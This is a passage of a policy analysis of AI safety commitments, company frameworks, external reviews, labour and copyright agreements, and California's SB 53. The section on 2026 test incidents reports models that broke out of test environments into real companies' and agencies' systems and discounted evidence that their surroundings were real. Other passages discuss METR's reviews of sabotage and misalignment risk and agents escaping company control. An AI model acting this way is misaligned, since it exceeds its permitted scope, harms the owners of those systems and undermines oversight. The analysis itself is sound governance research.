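The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a document. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, groups the promises under three outcomes, which the UK government summarised as managing severe risks, accountable governance and public transparency. The UK government also announced that the companies would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

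By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier safety framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the six with nothing comparable were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

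Twelve of the twenty companies, or sixty percent, had published a framework, which is a fairly poor result for a promise that a company can keep by putting a document online. At most those twelve had published the substance of what they promised. Only eight of the frameworks state conditions for halting development, so at least twelve of the twenty companies had not explained publicly when they would stop building a model.

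METR counts documents without endorsing their content. Its count has also become a weaker test of voluntary promises since January 2026, when California began requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework. If another developer covered by that law publishes one now, it may be doing so mainly because of the law rather than the pledge.

### Promises that companies rewrote

An audit against a company's current policy misses promises the company has withdrawn. A developer that kept eight of its ten promises would score 80 percent. If it deleted the other two before the audit, it would score 100 percent without changing its behaviour.

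At least two revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the company's obligations easier to meet, which is why the old versions matter. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026. Many revisions of such a policy are harmless or useful, since a developer learns which tests work.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against insiders who had, or could get, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Later that month it released the first model held to this standard. A company may reasonably think that nobody can yet stop such insiders, but an outsider who trusted the earlier version would have expected more protection.

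The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing both its competitors' progress and tests that no longer gave clear results.

Both reasons have some force, and models of races between developers support the first. But Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot sufficiently reduce, with no exception for competition. Its new policy promises a delay only in certain competitive situations, which is hard to reconcile with that commitment. No government publicly called this a breach, and none had an enforceable contract.

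OpenAI had made a smaller allowance for competition in April 2025. A new clause in its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions help auditors because they at least require a public announcement. But if several developers adopt such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for the rest.

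### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that it has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points. The four points are the layers of control described earlier: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a committee of the board.

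*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) brings together news reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft. The idea came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials helped shape the text. So the text began with one of the companies it was meant to restrain. In Bangladesh, by contrast, labour groups had been seeking a safety agreement a year before most brands signed one.

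Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. For example, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) included testing by independent experts.

The accord originally had no dates. In October a White House task force on AI, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and they agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

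| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Yes, if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
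| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company has complied | Only if the company reports on it |

These commitments are more precise than most of those made in 2023. A researcher could score the first three within a day of the deadline. But a company can meet them without making any model safer, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The final commitment is weaker still. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting, so a company whose committee never met could still claim to have tried.

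The content of the controls is also unsettled. They have to monitor models in "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined these areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Semafor. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor cannot do much with these categories until somebody specifies, for instance, how much help with a chemical weapon a model may give.

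Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. If the report goes no further, outsiders will learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

The timing roughly fits Segerson and Miceli's model. Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, which meets in early January, between the two deadlines. That made a federal AI law somewhat more likely, and the companies accepted somewhat firmer terms. But Trump could still veto a law, and a new task force would probably have wanted deadlines whoever won the election.

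### Supporters and critics

Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed the accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks also called the meeting the "Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference at which 44 countries agreed on a new economic order. That conference set up the International Monetary Fund, which had its own money and rules, whereas the accord has so far produced a task force and a list of dates.

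A better argument for the accord is that nobody yet knows which controls work best. A detailed law might hold companies to tests that stop being useful within months, as some of Anthropic's quick biology tests did. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

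In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can decide how much oversight to accept and what it covers. He is right about the most important terms, since each company sets its own internal standards and hires its own auditor. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also thinks voluntary steps do too little about the race between developers. He wants legal liability and regulation because the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Even Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, told reporters that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

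The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and warned that an audit would not prevent accidents. But he told AFP that companies cannot simply ignore such a code when calls for regulation are growing. Eight days before the accord, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not join them.

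Legislators may also use the accord as a draft. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that internal controls and outside auditors already appear in state and federal proposals. Companies that have employed auditors for a year would find it harder to argue that a law requiring auditors is impractical.

### The Dumfries House Principles

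In December 2026 several of the same companies signed another document, this time in Britain. King Charles had invited them and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts international discussions, drafted the document's ten principles. The signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They would be even harder to score than the 2023 commitments, because almost any company could argue that its models were safe by design.

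### An outside reviewer with access to private evidence

METR has examined some of the evidence that researchers working from public documents cannot see. Its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble a newer draft that METR had received.

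In August 2026 Anthropic published a much longer risk report, which raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it competently pursues something its developer did not intend.

METR published its assessment, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

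This is a qualified endorsement. If the models are safe mostly because their abilities are limited, the conclusion might not hold for the next model, even if Anthropic keeps every promise.

Private evidence can lower a company's score as well as raise it, so public scoring does not always understate compliance. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One case does not show whether private evidence more often lowers or raises scores, but researchers should not assume that silent companies are doing better than they appear.

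Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critical reviewer see this material. But METR still depends on a company's cooperation, and it cannot order a safeguard or delay a release. In a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. All four companies agreed to take part, and METR said that none had made it redact information important to its conclusions, apart from specific exceptions it noted. An auditor under the White House accord would need at least this much access, and preferably a right to it.

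### Test models that entered real systems

The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability. Models reached the internet from environments that should have been closed and entered systems belonging to other companies and, in some cases, government agencies.

After the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that Mascellino lists, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that its models' environments had been mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation. The company still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

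None of the earlier commitments clearly covered these incidents. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models for hacking ability and for autonomous control of other systems, and they were running roughly this kind of test when the incidents happened. They also promised to guard model weights, but that promise is about people stealing a model, and these models acted from inside their own test environments. The commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities arguably applied afterwards, and the companies disclosed what had happened.

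The Seoul commitments fit no better, because they concern severe risks and the decision to develop or deploy a model. If a model broke into someone else's network during a test before release and did limited damage, the incident might not cross any threshold in the developer's framework. The developer could therefore let this happen without violating its published policy.

A clause in the White House accord addresses unintended hacking. The accord came less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its fourth case, far sooner than Congress would normally pass a law. This speed is an advantage of a short voluntary text, but the organisations whose systems the models entered were not parties to the accord, and it gives them no right to compensation or even to an explanation.

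It is also doubtful that the accord's controls would have prevented the incidents. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems. If the report is correct, people at the company had noticed the danger but could not make executives act. A new internal team would need more authority than they had, and the accord lets the company decide how much to give it. The board committee might help if it received the warnings in time.

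Companies can also show restraint without an enforceable promise. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Public anger about the incidents may have contributed to the decision, and the company was free to continue the rollout.

### Developers outside the pledges

The accord covers fewer companies than its predecessors. Only five of the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments signed it, along with xAI, which had not made them. Six of the 12 companies with a frontier safety framework in December 2025 did not sign it: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Naver. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign although their chairmen, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed to the accord.

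No Chinese developer joined the 2023 commitments or the accord. The three that joined the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, were all among the six without a framework.

Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to assess misuse in frontier fields. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. Outsiders therefore have as much trouble checking these promises as they do checking those of American companies.

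Many of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, and users can remove the safeguards. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

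Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has signed none of the three pledges that the White House and the Seoul summit produced. Even if all six signatories of the accord kept a dangerous hacking ability from the public, people could download a model with a similar ability about half a year later, if the October estimate still holds. Nobody could enforce a safeguard on that model. The delay would still give software companies time to fix many of the flaws it could exploit.

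Developers outside the accord matter less for accidents inside the leading companies. Controls at OpenAI or Anthropic can stop their own models from entering other people's systems, whatever Moonshot does. These controls also apply to the most capable models first, because new abilities have usually appeared at these companies before anyone released them with open weights. But the companies' lead is short, and every month a signatory spends on an audit could reduce it unless developers outside the accord slow down too.

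## Case reports of AI agreements with affected parties

Nobody outside the companies can enforce the White House accord. Some writers, actors and journalists do have enforceable AI terms, but they won them from film studios and publishers, which mostly use AI systems built by others.

### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates for film and television writers with an alliance of studios and streaming companies. Its 2023 agreement, which followed a strike of almost five months, makes it less profitable for a studio to use AI to write a script, but does not prohibit it. Rewriting a script pays less than writing one, so a studio might generate a rough screenplay and hire a writer to fix it to save money. Under the WGA's *Know Your Rights*, AI output does not count as literary material, and the studio must treat the writer it hires as the script's first writer.

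According to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio must also tell writers if material it gives them contains AI output, and cannot make them use AI software. The rule on fees is easier to enforce than the rule on disclosure, because writers can see what they are paid but may have no way to tell whether a producer's outline came from a chatbot.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios did not settle whether studios may let AI companies train models on scripts. In 2023 the guild only reserved the right to argue that this was illegal or broke the agreement. Under the 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The WGA's summary mentions no duty to pay them. The guild's priority in 2026 was its strained health fund,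 for which it won at least $321 million, and this probably left it with less bargaining power on AI.

### Actors and their digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also went on strike in 2023. It won a rule that producers must get a performer's informed consent and pay the performer to create or use a digital replica, which is an AI copy of the performer's voice or likeness. The 2026 agreement fills gaps in that rule. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

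| What the producer wants to do | What it owes under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|
| Scan an actor to make a replica | Consent, pay and a business reason it could explain |
| Use a replica that somebody else made | Consent, at least the minimum daily rate and, where an actor would get them, residuals |
| Dub an actor into another language with a replica | Consent, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
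| Cast a "synthetic", an AI character that passes for a real but unidentifiable actor | Notice, bargaining and a showing of "significant additional value" |
| License performances to an outside company to train a public AI system | Notice and, if the union asks, a meeting |

The rule on synthetic performers was the most contested. Observers expected the union to demand that producers pay into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that such a demand was unacceptable because studios were not yet using synthetic performers. Studios have generally resisted writing rules for technology with no track record. AI developers could make the same objection to terms about a catastrophe that has never happened.

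The producer must show that a synthetic performer adds "significant additional value" compared with a replica of a real actor, who would have to be paid, but nobody has defined that term. In a dispute, the union can take the producer to arbitration and claim more than an actor's lost pay. This avoids the usual weakness of contract damages, being limited to the loss.

The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month. That delay may deter producers who have booked a crew and a soundstage more than the damages do. A month of compulsory negotiation before a model's release could similarly pressure an AI developer, especially if its rivals were about to release their own models.

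Two less prominent clauses would be useful in an AI safety agreement. Under the first, a producer that transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for how that company treats it, unless the union approves the new owner and the new owner accepts the same duties, including arbitration. A developer that sells or shares a model's weights could have the same responsibility. The second clause bans using a performer's replica during a strike wherever the performer could have refused the work. Tesla used staff from abroad to keep its Swedish workshops open during a strike, but a studio with good enough replicas might not need replacement staff.

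The clause on training applies only when a producer licenses performances to an unaffiliated company. Amazon makes films and also develops AI models, so its studio could apparently give performances to Amazon's own AI researchers without notifying the union.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of voters approved the contract, though only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. Like the writers' contract, it lasts four years instead of the usual three, so Hollywood will have largely the same AI rules in early 2030, even if the technology's capabilities have changed by then.

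At least one company has allegedly ignored its duty to negotiate. In 2025 the video game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader character with an AI-generated version of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain. The union alleged that Llama Productions, the company behind the character, had replaced the work of other actors who imitate that voice and had neither notified the union nor bargained with it. The duty to bargain comes from a statute, so even a strong union relied partly on legislation to defend its place in the negotiations.

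### The journalists who got two AI products shut down

The clearest test of an AI clause so far comes from Politico, an American political news company. Its journalists' first union contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect their jobs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

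In August 2024 Politico published AI-written summaries of the Democratic convention on its homepage. It also offered subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports citing its journalists' work. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that Politico had released both without human editing or notice to the union. The summaries contained uncorrected factual errors, and the reports had "glaring errors".

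The arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025 but left the two sides to work out a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Both accounts come from the union's side, but the outcome is hard to dispute.

The contract let an outsider enforce standards that Politico had written for itself. A frontier safety framework copied into a contract would work the same way, and the developer could no longer revise the framework alone. Politico's standards were fairly easy to apply, since an arbitrator can read a summary and see that it is wrong.

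Readers also benefited, although the union did not represent them. Its members had reason to care about accuracy because errors under Politico's name damage their reputations. An affected party can protect the public when their interests align, but an actor's consent to a replica does much less for anyone else.

However, the process took 15 months from the first grievance to the ruling and about 21 months to the remedy, and the report tool seems to have stayed available for most of that time. A frontier developer can release several models in 21 months. For a dangerous model, an agreement would need an arbitrator who could order a halt within days, before deciding who was right.

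### Bargaining with the user of AI

Most AI clauses bind employers that use AI, not the companies that develop it. OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* describes two union databases. One grew from about 140 clauses on digital technology in April 2023 to more than 500, and the other contains 23 agreements on AI and management by algorithm. Typical clauses cover monitoring, training, personal data and the right to contest an automated decision.

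Politico's union could remove a product from Politico, but it could not make the developer of the underlying model change the model or keep other publishers from using it. If enough employers demanded the same safeguard, a developer might supply it to all its customers. But employers would be more likely to demand reliable summaries than tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

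Microsoft is an exception because it is both a developer and an employer. Quality testers at its video game subsidiary ZeniMax voted to unionise in 2023 and negotiated a clause on AI. The clause requires ZeniMax to notify the union when AI may affect members' work and to negotiate over the effects if asked, the Communications Workers of America reports in Speed Matters. Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* calls the full contract Microsoft's first with a union in the United States. According to Insider Gaming, the contract has a grievance procedure, so the testers can pursue a breach. But the clause covers how ZeniMax uses AI in their jobs and gives them no say over the models Microsoft sells.

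### The AFL-CIO and Microsoft

In December 2023, the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 American and international unions with 12.5 million members, announced a partnership with Microsoft on AI. The joint announcement (Microsoft, 2023) lists three goals: teaching workers and union leaders about AI, bringing workers' views into its development, and promoting public policy on skills. Microsoft promised to host summits where workers could meet its developers and help design "worker-centered technology". The two also agreed on a framework under which Microsoft would stay neutral if its employees tried to join a union.

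GeekWire reported that the first summit took place at Microsoft's headquarters in 2024. In April 2026, Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* still listed the partnership as active. The article also described a new arrangement with the construction unions that offers workers free AI courses and credentials.

The AFL-CIO can apparently enforce very little of its partnership with Microsoft. Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership* notes that the full terms are not public and that the partnership does not seem to be a collective agreement or any other binding contract. The announcement names no arbitrator to hear a complaint if Microsoft listened at a summit but changed nothing. It was also unclear whether the partnership would involve OpenAI, whose main backer at the time was Microsoft.

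Neutrality is probably the most valuable part of Microsoft's partnership with the AFL-CIO. An earlier neutrality agreement with Microsoft covered ZeniMax, and the company recognised the testers' union as soon as they voted. That union then won an enforceable clause on AI. A loose partnership can therefore lead to stronger agreements, but only for Microsoft's employees, not for the millions of AFL-CIO members who may have to use Microsoft's AI at other companies.

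### Authors, publishers and the price of a book

Publishers have bargained directly with AI developers because they own material the developers want. Politico's owner is the German publisher Axel Springer (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). In December 2023, Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism in return for payment. The journalists who wrote the articles could negotiate only with Axel Springer.

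In 2024 the book publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title, half of the total fee, if they agreed to license older non-fiction books to an AI company for three years. The deal limited how much of a book's text the model could reproduce. This limit was negotiated with a developer and is enforceable as a contract, but it protects the book's sales rather than the public.

The largest agreement between authors and an AI developer began as a lawsuit against Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, before legal fees. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The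 Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw any models. The settlement covers past conduct and gives the company no licence for the future. It also leaves out most of the seven million copies, partly because a book qualified only if its owner had registered the copyright in time.

The authors got most of their bargaining power from a statute. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, which comes to between $375 million and $75 billion for 500,000 works. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to pay $1.5 billion, even though it had a fair chance of doing better at trial. People whom an AI model might endanger have no comparable claim, because no law sets damages per person for skipping a safety test.

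The fair use ruling also weakens authors in future negotiations. If a developer may buy one copy of a book and train on it, the author can hardly prevent the training by refusing a licence. Other courts may decide differently, and publishers can still charge for material that is not on sale, such as archives and future news.

### Collective bargaining over data

A single author has little influence over a developer that trains on millions of books. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers and ordinary users form coalitions and appoint trusted organisations to negotiate for them. Information is cheap to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A coalition that controls access to its members' work could keep the price higher, much as a union does with wages.

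Vincent and colleagues want coalitions to negotiate not only money but also reporting requirements and limits on how developers use the finished model. A coalition of biologists could in principle release its data only to developers that test for misuse. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have so much political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. But they also want governments to create exemptions from antitrust law, so their plan needs some help from the state.

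This plan faces a serious difficulty because a developer that dislikes a coalition's terms can often find similar information elsewhere, or train its model on the output of a competitor that did pay. Vincent and colleagues mention that labs already train on the output of leading models. They recommend that coalitions release information in ways that prevent such indirect access, but this may be hard once a model trained on that information is on sale.

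Under extended collective licensing in the Nordic countries, an organisation that represents many authors in a field signs a licence, and the law extends it to similar works by authors who never joined. Those authors are entitled to equal treatment and can usually opt out. Nordic broadcasters, schools and libraries have relied on such licences for decades because they could not ask every author individually. The system resembles Finland's extension of wage agreements, except that it binds the sellers (here, authors) rather than the buyers.

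Extended collective licensing for AI training is at an early stage at best. STIM, a Swedish music rights organisation, introduced an AI licence in 2025, but it is an ordinary collective licence for the works STIM represents. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in 2024 that would have allowed extended licences for AI training, then withdrew it in January 2025 after many authors objected. Some feared that an organisation they had not chosen would sell their work cheaply. EU law also limits extended licences to use within the country that grants them, so a Danish licence would not cover training done in Texas.

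The Anthropic settlement similarly bound every author in the group who did not opt out in time, and a judge had to approve it as fair to them. An agreement made on behalf of the public would probably need a check like this, since most of the people it covered would never have heard of it.

### Towns and data centres

Data centres cause problems for nearby residents that users elsewhere don't experience. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes housing delays in parts of London where data centres compete for electricity, and conflicts over water around Santiago in Chile. Some towns sign community benefit agreements, in which a company promises money or limits on nuisance in return for local support.

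In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a rezoning request for a huge data centre that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The property developer sued, and the township settled in October. The developer agreed to pay about $14 million, mainly for fire services and farmland preservation, and accepted limits on noise and a cooling system that reuses its water. The settlement was a court judgment, so the township can return to court if the developer breaks it.

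These terms are enforceable, and a resident with a sound meter can help monitor some of them. But the township negotiated under threat of a lawsuit it could barely afford, and opponents of the project did not get what they wanted. Large companies can also choose between many locations, as Marciniak notes, so a town that asks for too much may lose the project to a neighbour.

Regulators and courts have dealt with some of the same problems for whole regions. Ohio introduced special electricity tariffs that make data centres carry more of the financial risk of new power infrastructure. Unlike a local agreement, a tariff protects customers in towns with no data centre to bargain over. A Chilean environmental court required an assessment of one project in Santiago to include its effects on the climate.

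### Employees as a check on their own companies

An AI developer's staff have advantages that towns and authors lack. They know which tests the company skipped, and it cannot easily replace its best researchers. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, 738 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and the company reinstated him within days. In *Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech*, Paslaski (2024) sees this as proof that organised tech workers can rival a government's power over their employers.

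OpenAI's employees overruled its board, which had a legal duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit. This shows that employees have power, but not that they would use it for safety. Many of them had a financial stake in the company. Staff whose wealth depends on a successful product have a reason to oppose a delay, even if they worry about the risks.

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names a few days later, including Anthropic's chief executive. The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that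 the signatories wanted the means to coordinate later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

The statement suggests that many insiders doubt their companies can slow down without a government's help, as models of races between developers would predict. It is hardly a demand by workers against managers, since executives also signed it and it contains no request to employers or threat to strike.

Google's history shows why some employees want a contract. In 2018, workers successfully petitioned the company not to renew an agreement with the US Department of Defense on AI for warfare. Google also promised not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools, but later dropped that commitment. More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing a new deal it made with the department in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The 2018 petition had given employees nothing to enforce when the company changed its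 position.

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions, after 98 percent of those who voted in one of them supported the bid. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* lists their demands, which include restoring the scrapped commitment and ending the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries. Google declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through a conciliation service.

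The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, on 12 November. They want the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot whose result the company would have to respect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. The union would negotiate for 1,200 employees, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). The organisers want a contractual right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology for automated killing.

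Legislation has helped the DeepMind unions. Their application relies on a statutory procedure, and Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions access to workplaces. But even if the application succeeds, British law would require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays and nothing else, so Google could refuse to discuss military contracts or safety tests.

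American employers can refuse to negotiate over most subjects other than wages, hours and working conditions. Paslaski expects companies to use this rule to resist demands about responsible AI, but argues that unions could start with protections for their own members and spread them from one contract to the next. The Alphabet Workers Union, which has more than 1,400 members, avoids the restriction by not seeking official certification. It can campaign on any issue, but has no legal right to collective bargaining and no contract to enforce.

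A right to refuse dangerous work would fit more naturally into an employment contract than a power to stop a release would. It might still matter, because a developer might not find enough volunteers for a reckless project. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were worried about AI taking over more of the research, which would weaken this protection.

### Who could bargain for the public?

None of the published terms that unions, authors or towns obtained requires a developer to test for catastrophic risks or delay a dangerous model.

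State officials have come closer to negotiating an agreement on behalf of affected parties. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its reorganisation as a more conventional company. They represented the public and had leverage because they could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments on safety. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit kept the authority to halt the release of a model, and on safety and security the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

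OpenAI's arrangement with the attorneys general is probably the nearest thing to a negotiated agreement on catastrophic risk. Its main weakness is that OpenAI's own committee decides whether to halt a release, and the attorneys general cannot order a halt themselves. They can monitor whether the committee keeps its powers, but they would find it much harder to show that the committee had used them badly.

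Other officials have asked developers to negotiate with each other. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on all leading labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The public would not be a party to such an agreement, and the developers would decide among themselves how much risk other people should bear.

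A legislator or attorney general could demand a seat in those talks, but would need something to offer or withhold. California and Delaware had that leverage over OpenAI because it began as a charity, but Google, Meta and xAI have no charity for an attorney general to protect.

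## Laws that build on companies' own safety rules

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its reorganisation. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lets the state's attorney general sue a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework, even if the developer doesn't need his cooperation.

### What SB 53 makes binding

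California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Each of these companies must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set any of the thresholds. This approach is close to the reflexive law that Teubner proposed, except that the companies have nobody to negotiate with.

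The developer can also change the framework on its own, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a company relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and announce the change weeks later, though a judge might not accept that reading. A Swedish employer that wanted to change a collective agreement would have to persuade the union or wait for the agreement to expire.

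When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

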